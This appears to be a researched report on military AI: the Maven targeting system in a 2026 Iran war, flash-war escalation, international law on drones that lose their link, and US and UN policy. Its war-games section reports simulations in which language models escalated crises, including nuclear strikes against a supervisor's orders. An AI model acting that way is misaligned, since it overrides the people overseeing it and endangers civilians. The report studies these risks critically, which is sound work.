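If one army takes ten minutes to attack a lorry after sighting it and its enemy takes one minute, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h will move 10 km before the slower army attacks but only 1 km before the faster one does. The faster army therefore acts on much fresher information, and its attacks change the battlefield while the slower army is still planning. If those attacks destroy a gun that the plan relied on, the slower army's staff have to start again. The slower army spends more and more of its time reacting, which is the popular reading of Boyd's phrase about operating inside an opponent's loop.

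An army that decides more slowly than its enemy looks for steps to remove, and waiting for a person's approval is an obvious one. Once it removes that step, its enemy loses the lead and has the same reason to cut further. Both may end up with less human review and no advantage over each other. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting".

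American commanders value speed for similar reasons. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, saying AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Speed matters for warnings as well as for missile defence and attacks on mobile launchers. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who says AI cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 150 metres a second covers 180 km in 20 minutes, so it could pass over a missile battery before the slower warning arrived.

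The pressure to drop human approval is likely to be strong only where approval takes up much of the total time an attack needs. If a drone needs 20 minutes to reach its target and an officer needs ten seconds to approve the attack, removing the officer saves less than 1% of that time.

Faster targeting decisions speed up a campaign only as far as its other steps allow. An attack might take ten hours: three to find the target, two to choose and approve it, three to get an aircraft there and two to learn whether the strike worked. Cutting the choice and approval to two seconds would make that step 3,600 times faster but shorten the attack by only about a fifth. Ending the war also depends on what a government will accept, which targeting software does not determine.

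### AI-assisted target lists in Iran

The Pentagon's main software for speeding up the decision loop at headquarters is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it puts drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user picks one, the software compares the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Klare adds that the software can read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes.

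Maven runs mostly in data centres, not on drones. In 2024 its Middle East version drew on 179 data sources. It also uses large language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, to answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Published figures for the campaign measure different things. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of the daily pace of strikes, while Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a *Washington Post* report on how many targets Maven could process.

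| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| Targets struck in the first 38 days | More than 13,000 | Klare |
| Targets struck per day after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Al-Monitor |
| Targets Maven can process per day | 5,000, up from fewer than 100 before AI | Rudaw |

If the last figure is right, Maven could process at least ten times as many targets a day as American forces were striking, so something else limited the rate of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and weapons or the number of targets worth hitting. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

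Maven's effect on staffing looks larger than its effect on time. Palantir's chief technology officer said that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. By those figures, the work became about 13 times faster, while the labour required fell by a factor of at least 650. Palantir sells the software, so there is reason to be cautious about its comparison. However, an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24, quoted by CSIS, similarly found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

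Outsiders can't tell how many of the Iranian targets Maven found. Planners probably knew about many of the fixed bases long before the war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the extent of AI's use in the war as unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor.

The number of strikes did not decide the war either. Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region, but in late November O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is evidence against a claim by one of Maven's admirers, quoted in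 Al-Monitor, that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. It doesn't show that speed was useless, because a slower campaign might have gone worse for the United States.

### How much human review remained?

Officially, people review every target. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels AI produces, and Klare writes that officers "supposedly" check each target before a strike. Public accounts don't give the number of reviewers or the time they spent. If 20 people had worked around the clock on the first day's 1,000 targets, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have had less than six minutes for each.

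A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170 people. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The building had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations can be true, because software can pass on an old mistake faster than people would have. Since the school was a fixed building, taking another day to check it would have had little downside.

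Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing practice. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

The evidence from earlier conflicts is also thin. Israel used target-recommendation systems such as Gospel and Lavender for years before the Iran war. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, but that figure does not measure the accuracy of its analysis. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) links early American use of Maven in Somalia to increased civilian harm and finds no evidence that it reduced harm, although a rise in harm during that period does not prove that Maven caused it.

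### How two automated forces could escalate

Imagine two forces with autonomous drones, a kilometre apart. A detector on one side mistakes a harmless vehicle for a missile launcher, and two drones attack it. The other side's software replies with half as many drones again, and the first side's software follows the same rule. The size of the attacks then grows like this:

next attack by the same side = its last attack × a × b

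Here a and b are the two sides' reply ratios. If both are 1.5, the attack more than doubles in size with every round trip, and the original two drones become about 115 after five. At 30 metres a second, those ten flights take less than six minutes and lead to a battle larger than either side planned. If one side replies with only half as many drones as it faced, a × b falls to 0.75 and the exchange dies out, so one cautious side can stop it by accepting some losses.

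Real forces would run out of drones, and there is no public evidence that any army has programmed such replies. The example shows how two rules that look reasonable separately can be dangerous together. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a second route to escalation, with people nominally in charge. Commanders with a few minutes to respond to a reported invasion might accept the software's recommendation because they can't verify it in time.

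In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that leaders may take dangerous steps before any fighting starts. If they fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think, they may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give subordinates the authority to launch them.

### What war games and simulations have found

In a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how independently their machines could act. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

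CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises predictions of "flash wars" for resting on untested hypotheses. It reports its own 2023 experiment, which randomly divided 29 people with at least ten years in national security into two groups. Both faced the same nuclear-armed rival, whose scripted moves grew steadily more aggressive. Only one group learned how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

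That result is weak evidence against a flash war. With 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested how people respond to information about a rival's AI, while the flash-war argument concerns machines that act before people can respond.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models took the place of leaders. They played eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested showed some escalation, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

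Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice to that level.

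Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. No model made a concession, and after a nuclear threat or strike the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

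The models' advice is also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, although some of the disagreement may come from shuffling the order of the options.

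These experiments are more relevant to language models that advise headquarters, as Maven's do, than to a drone's image detector, which can't choose whether to start a war. Even at headquarters, a real commander could reject the advice, ask for other options or contact the enemy.

### How good is the flash-crash comparison?

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that regulators traced the start of the crash to one trader's program, which was selling 75,000 contracts tied to a share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

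Other programs began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers. A program that follows volume sells faster when volume rises. At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the original program kept selling for another six minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

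The crash supports part of the flash-war argument, because each program followed its own rule and the harm came from their combined effect. *Preventing a flash war* adds that human investors worsened the fall by selling too, so human involvement did not guarantee calm.

A flash war would be harder to stop than a stock market flash crash in some respects. War has no authority that can pause both sides the way an exchange can pause trading. Deaths can't be reversed the way regulators can cancel mistaken trades. A damaging attack also gives the victim a reason to retaliate, whereas falling prices eventually attract buyers.

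Physical distance can slow escalation. A trading program can send an order almost instantly, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second needs nearly an hour to cover 100 km. Leaders could use that time to call it back if it still has a link. A flash battle between ships or drones that are already close together is therefore more plausible than a whole war that starts and ends before anyone can intervene. Cyberattacks have no flight time, so they more closely resemble a market flash crash.

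### Why automation might also calm a crisis

Software can wait longer before firing than frightened soldiers can. A crew that thinks a missile is coming may fire to save their own lives. A drone has no crew to protect, so its owners can program it to hold fire until the threat is certain, though they may lose a few drones by waiting.

Leaders may find it easier to accept the loss of a drone than the loss of a crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may also take more risks with drones, and a RAND war game suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

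Speeding up one part of the decision loop can leave more time for another. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and confirming the launch takes four, leaders have six minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in one minute gives them nine. Horowitz makes this argument for nuclear warning, but the extra time helps only if leaders use it to question the warning. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

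A slow defence is also risky. If a battery can approve only six shots a minute, an enemy with 30 missiles has a reason to fire them all at once. In a loose parallel from Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was so reliably restrained without a deadline that opponents escalated against it, and it lost every game against the other models. Automatic missile defence can therefore make war less likely, although automatic retaliation makes a war harder to stop.

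Governments also have reasons to keep control of escalation. Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders don't want to limit their own options. He expects the most dangerous uses of AI to come from nuclear states that doubt they could strike back after a first attack, because they have the most to gain from a faster response. According to RAND's broader work on deterrence, a single technology is rarely the main reason deterrence fails, and the risk is greatest when several technologies worsen an existing problem.

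### Stopping an accidental exchange

Leaders talking over a hotline couldn't act fast enough to stop a six-minute drone battle, but they could keep it from becoming a war by explaining that the attack was an accident. Players in the CSIS experiment wanted direct contact with the rival because they worried that its automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

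Rivals could also agree beforehand on how their uncrewed systems should behave when they meet. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Participating countries would share information about systems in the field and notify each other of deployments. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. One problem is that nobody can tell from the outside how much autonomy a drone has.

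For nuclear weapons, the simplest measure is to keep the launch decision with people. President Biden and President Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some such commitment. Keeping the decision with people doesn't prevent AI from shaping the warnings and options they receive.

*Preventing a flash war* proposes automatic pauses based on the stock market's circuit breakers. After the 2010 crash, exchanges had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The military version would measure escalation by the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon involved. If these rose too quickly, a treaty would require every side's systems to pause or scale back attacks. Surveillance would continue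 so that commanders could see what was happening.

The pause would have to be long enough for people to understand the situation. An advisory committee found that a five-second trading pause had worked in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Leaders deciding whether an attack was deliberate would probably need hours. An aggressor could keep ground it had just seized during those hours, or avoid triggering a pause by staying below the threshold as it advanced. Each side would also have to trust that the other's weapons had paused.

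Even without a treaty, an army can extend its own limit on the number of attacks to cover replies, while its missile defences continue to work automatically. In the example of the two forces a kilometre apart, a side that allowed one reply would stop after it until a commander decided otherwise, even if its enemy had promised nothing.

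## What does existing law require when nobody can watch the strike?

Existing law does not ban a drone that loses its link and then chooses its own target. It requires the people who launch the drone to do everything feasible beforehand to make sure it will hit only military targets and won't cause excessive civilian harm. They can do this fairly well when the targets are tanks in an empty desert, but much less well when they are lorries on a busy road. If the drone kills the wrong people, the state that used it may owe compensation. Prosecutors would struggle to convict an individual unless they could show that the person intended the deaths or knew they would follow.

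### A drone looking for fuel tankers

The main IHL rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, Britain and Australia are parties. The United States never ratified the treaty, but accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds all states. The treaty places its duties on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack, and they can't transfer those duties to a drone.

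Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road 150 km behind the front. The target profile is "fuel tanker" because scouts photographed army tankers there that morning. An hour into the 90-minute flight, the drone permanently loses its link, and its software continues the mission.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A tanker that refuels army vehicles is a military objective, while an identical one that supplies a village is not. The two look the same on camera, so whether the strike is lawful depends on what the commander knew about the traffic. If only the army uses the road, "fuel tanker" may be an adequate target description. If civilian tankers use it too, the drone will attack both kinds without distinction, which the treaty forbids.

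Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that this is difficult here because developers teach the model what a category looks like, but nobody shows it the specific object it will strike. The commander can verify that army tankers use the road, but not that this tanker belongs to the army. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. It is easier to accept if the whole mission counts as one attack, beginning at launch, than if each strike is a separate attack that needs its own check. On either view, a commander who could have checked the road using a second drone with a working link should have done so.

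When attackers can't tell whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is one. Anyone programming a drone to attack people would have to turn this rule into a score threshold, which an engineer might choose months before the strike. The law doesn't specify that threshold. The same threshold leaves more doubt in a crowded town, where more of the detections are false, than in an empty trench line.

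Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect, so a bad outcome doesn't prove a violation. The commander who sends the tanker drone has to estimate the harm without knowing where on the road it will strike. Say one of the ten kilometres runs through a village, where an explosion would kill five civilians, and a strike anywhere else would kill none. If the tanker is equally likely to be at any point, one strike in ten would kill five people. The average of half a death per strike might look acceptable for several tonnes of army fuel, but a pilot could have waited for the tanker to leave the village.

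The duty to take precautions helps here because it requires attackers to choose feasible methods that keep civilian harm low. Excluding the village from the search area would prevent those deaths while giving up about a tenth of the opportunities to strike. A commander who could draw that boundary would find it hard to justify leaving the village in.

### Who can cancel the attack?

The treaty requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The tanker drone's crew could call off the attack during the first hour. In the last half-hour, a civilian fuel delivery could replace the army convoy, and nobody would see the change or be able to stop the drone.

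The law doesn't forbid artillery shells, which can't be recalled after firing either, but a shell is in the air for only about a minute. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, but it is usually aimed at a building somebody has checked. The tanker drone flies unobserved for a long time toward a target nobody has seen, which makes it harder to defend legally than a shell or a cruise missile.

No rule expressly requires attackers to keep the ability to cancel a strike. The duty extends only to feasible precautions, and military considerations count in deciding what is feasible. A commander who can attack the same fuel convoy tomorrow has little reason to let a drone continue after its link fails, while one attacking a launcher that is about to fire has a much stronger reason. A commander who does let the drone continue has to estimate civilian harm on the basis that nobody will be able to correct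 a mistake.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes with each update

While developing or acquiring a new weapon, parties to the 1977 treaty must check whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the result.

Reviewers can fire a few hundred shells and measure where they land. They can test a recognition model too, but testing it on overcast days would teach them little about how it behaves on a wet road in low sun. They could approve the drone only for conditions in which it has been tested, such as daytime attacks on tanks in open country.

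Updates also complicate legal review. A developer may retrain the model every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage, and each version can make different mistakes in the same aircraft. The treaty does not specify how large a change makes a weapon new. Soldiers would be using outdated models if every update needed months of review, but untested ones if updates needed no review. A state could compromise by running each update through a fixed set of tests and repeating the full legal review when the target profile or the intended surroundings change.

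### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

Suppose the drone destroys a civilian tanker and kills its driver. Four kinds of legal responsibility could be relevant.

| Kind of responsibility | Who may be liable | What a claimant or prosecutor has to show | Main difficulty with the tanker drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crime | The person who launched the drone or ordered the launch | A criminal state of mind, usually intent or knowledge | Nobody chose this tanker |
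| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, which the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A drone can't commit a crime |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces used the drone | A breach of the state's obligations | Few courts can hear the case |
| Manufacturer liability | The company that built the drone or its model | Usually a defect, under national law | Military suppliers often have legal protection |

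Some lawyers see no gap in the law. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons because people decide to use them. The officer who launched the tanker drone chose the weapon, the road and the target profile, and knew that the link might fail. A Pentagon official similarly said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

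Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this fails in court. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. The article cites the Zaporizhzhia strike as an example, on the grounds that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. That case may be easier to prosecute than the article suggests, because people also chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city.

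Both sides can be right, because Schmitt's argument is about who has the legal duty and the reply is about whom a court can convict. The size of the gap depends on what the person knew before launch. If an officer loads the profile "person" and sends the drone to a crowded market, the officer plainly meant to kill civilians, and the choice of weapon hardly matters. If a well-tested model makes an unforeseeable mistake, there is probably no crime, just as when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake.

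Cases are difficult when the officer knew of a substantial risk. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If tests show that one strike in ten hits a civilian vehicle, an officer who launches a single drone can say that a correct hit was far more likely. If the errors are independent, an officer who launches 50 can be 99.5% sure of hitting at least one civilian vehicle (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). It is unsettled whether a court would judge the 50 launches together or one at a time. Some courts have also accepted less than full intent. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

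Command responsibility has a lower standard, "should have known", but it doesn't fill this gap. It holds superiors responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, and a drone is not legally a subordinate. It could apply if an officer launched drones unlawfully and a general ignored the reports.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, generally without proof of a criminal state of mind. The 1977 treaty requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The tanker driver's family would not need to identify a guilty officer, but somebody would still have to show a breach, such as a failure to check whether civilians used the road. International courts can usually hear such a claim only if the state has accepted their authority.

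A claim against the manufacturer depends on national law. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A model could meet a specification such as finding 95% of tanks in test images and still misidentify vehicles on a real road. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable for such weapons and criticizes the text under discussion at the UN for giving them no responsibility.

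Even without a crime, people expect somebody to answer for a mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander, took responsibility for the decision, and could explain what each source had reported, whereas the officer who launched the tanker drone could explain only the instructions it carried. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. The drone officer might be legally answerable for a death they don't feel they chose.

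### Could a drone that looks again spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with unguided artillery. A shell can't change course if a bus stops beside the target, but a drone with a camera can take another picture a second before impact and turn away. President Trump claims more broadly in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

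People also make mistakes that a machine might avoid. Zampaglione and colleagues note that drone pilots suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors. Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome in 2009 by combining the sensor reports and flagging contradictions between them.

But a drone steering at a target that a pilot has marked can also look again. So the comparison with a shell supports putting a camera and recognition software on the weapon, but gives only weak support for letting the software choose the target. The legal duty of precaution also requires a commander to consider the weapons that are actually available. If the unit has piloted drones that can reach the road, it isn't enough that an autonomous one would do less harm than artillery.

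The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that machines can apply the protections that international humanitarian law gives to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters. These protections often depend on behaviour, which a label such as "tank" leaves out. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones because someone watching the video could see their raised hands. A developer could add a label for raised hands, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them.

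Ramos similarly argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but that in a ruined street a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks more data won't solve this, because soldiers have to infer what the child intends. That may underestimate future models, but it fairly describes the detectors that drones carry now. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and argues that the law requires a weapon's behaviour to be fully predictable in advance, which isn't possible for many AI weapons. The treaty, however, requires only feasible precautions, not perfect prediction. The ICRC has nonetheless called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

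Software that can only call off an attack avoids much of this dispute. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the link fails, and the onboard model calls off the attack if it detects a person or an ambulance nearby. A false detection then means the army misses a chance to destroy the tank, whereas a false detection by a model that chooses the target can kill someone. If the model misses an ambulance, the passengers are no worse off than if the drone had carried no such software.

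A weapon that kills fewer civilians per attack can still kill more in total if it is used more often. Suppose artillery kills an average of 0.5 civilians for each vehicle it attacks, and an autonomous drone kills 0.1. Replacing 100 artillery attacks with 100 drone attacks would cut expected civilian deaths from 50 to 10. But if the drones are so cheap that the army attacks 600 vehicles, the total rises to 60. These numbers are invented, and no public figures allow a real comparison.

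### What the US directive requires

American policy adds its own conditions to the law. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons, and that definition determines which weapons need extra approval. The definition has barely changed since 2012. The original version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered weapons that act "without further intervention by a human operator", and the 2023 version dropped the word "human". Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

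The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this phrase has been a key part of the American position at the UN, and the 2023 update left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the update missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The wording allows all of that judgement to be exercised before launch, so the tanker drone could comply. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

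A more specific provision, which matters more for a drone without a link, requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The tanker drone may carry on after losing contact as long as it stays within its limits. If a headwind delays it past its time limit, it must stop the attack because it can't contact an operator to get more time.

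Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Retraining a model to recognise the same tanks under new netting might not require new approval, but adding fuel tankers to the target profile probably would.

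The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

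The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. Some weapons are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, as Tan notes in Just Security, so they could reach soldiers without the senior review. Letting them choose their own targets later would require approval, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether anyone had given it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the process.

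The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed surveillance drones or software that doesn't count as a weapon. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it also doesn't cover early research, including prototypes in field experiments.

### Has the policy changed since 2025?

The 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026, although the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as pending in the week of the deadline. The memorandum also requires a review every year. Until now, the Pentagon has had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years.

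The memorandum could support either a stricter or a looser rule for drones that lose contact. It calls for rapid adoption and fewer barriers, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct the tanker drone after its link fails. A new directive could either require such drones to stop or count limits set before launch as sufficient control.

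Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent a "compressed" rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy from endangering American troops and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 did not replace the directive, which the June memorandum treats as still in force. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, states its aim as "Military AI Dominance", and NOTUS quotes its goal of an "AI-first" fighting force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract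 changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon retaliated. Where suppliers can't set their own limits, only the law and the Pentagon's policies remain, so their vagueness about unobserved strikes matters more.

Congress may make part of the policy binding. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, it would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The intervention requirement would rule out the tanker drone if it applied until impact, but would change little if a stop button that works only while the link is up were enough. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate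 Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

### Britain and Australia

British, American and NATO policies all use the word "appropriate", which gives them similar flexibility, though the British policy sounds stricter than the American one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes the British position as "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases settles whether a drone may choose a target after losing its link.

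According to The Cove, 42 states supported meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join them, and the site describes Australia's position as permissive and in line with those of Britain and the United States. However, a treaty requires Britain and Australia to review new weapons, while the United States reviews them under its own policy, which a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite in 90 days.

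## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

States have agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon and on a set of principles for using one, but not on any new binding rule. An expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted both by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, the treaty's 128 parties gave the group two more years to work out an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. A drone that keeps searching for targets after a jammer cuts its link could probably comply with the September text, at least as Türkiye, one of the states that accepted it, reads it.

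### A forum in which one state can stop the rest

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty from 1980. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol, because states agreed to it in 1995, before blinding lasers had come into general use.

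CCW parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Sixty-six of them were CCW parties, just over half of the treaty's members, which would be enough to win a majority vote but not to override an objection.

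Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold informal meetings. They created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Despite its name, any party can take part. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people can't transfer their accountability to machines.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that this draft was already good enough to start negotiations.

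The group met formally for 30 days over three years and was still negotiating on the last evening. All of its members then accepted the result, but several states stressed how little it committed them to. France and Portugal had reminded the others that the group was not writing a treaty.

### When does a drone count as an autonomous weapon?

The drone example from the previous section is a useful test of the September text. A commander sends the drone to search ten kilometres of road for fuel tankers, and an hour into the flight a jammer permanently cuts its link.

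Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". To be covered, the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The tanker drone fits this description even before the jamming starts, because nobody has chosen which tanker it will hit.

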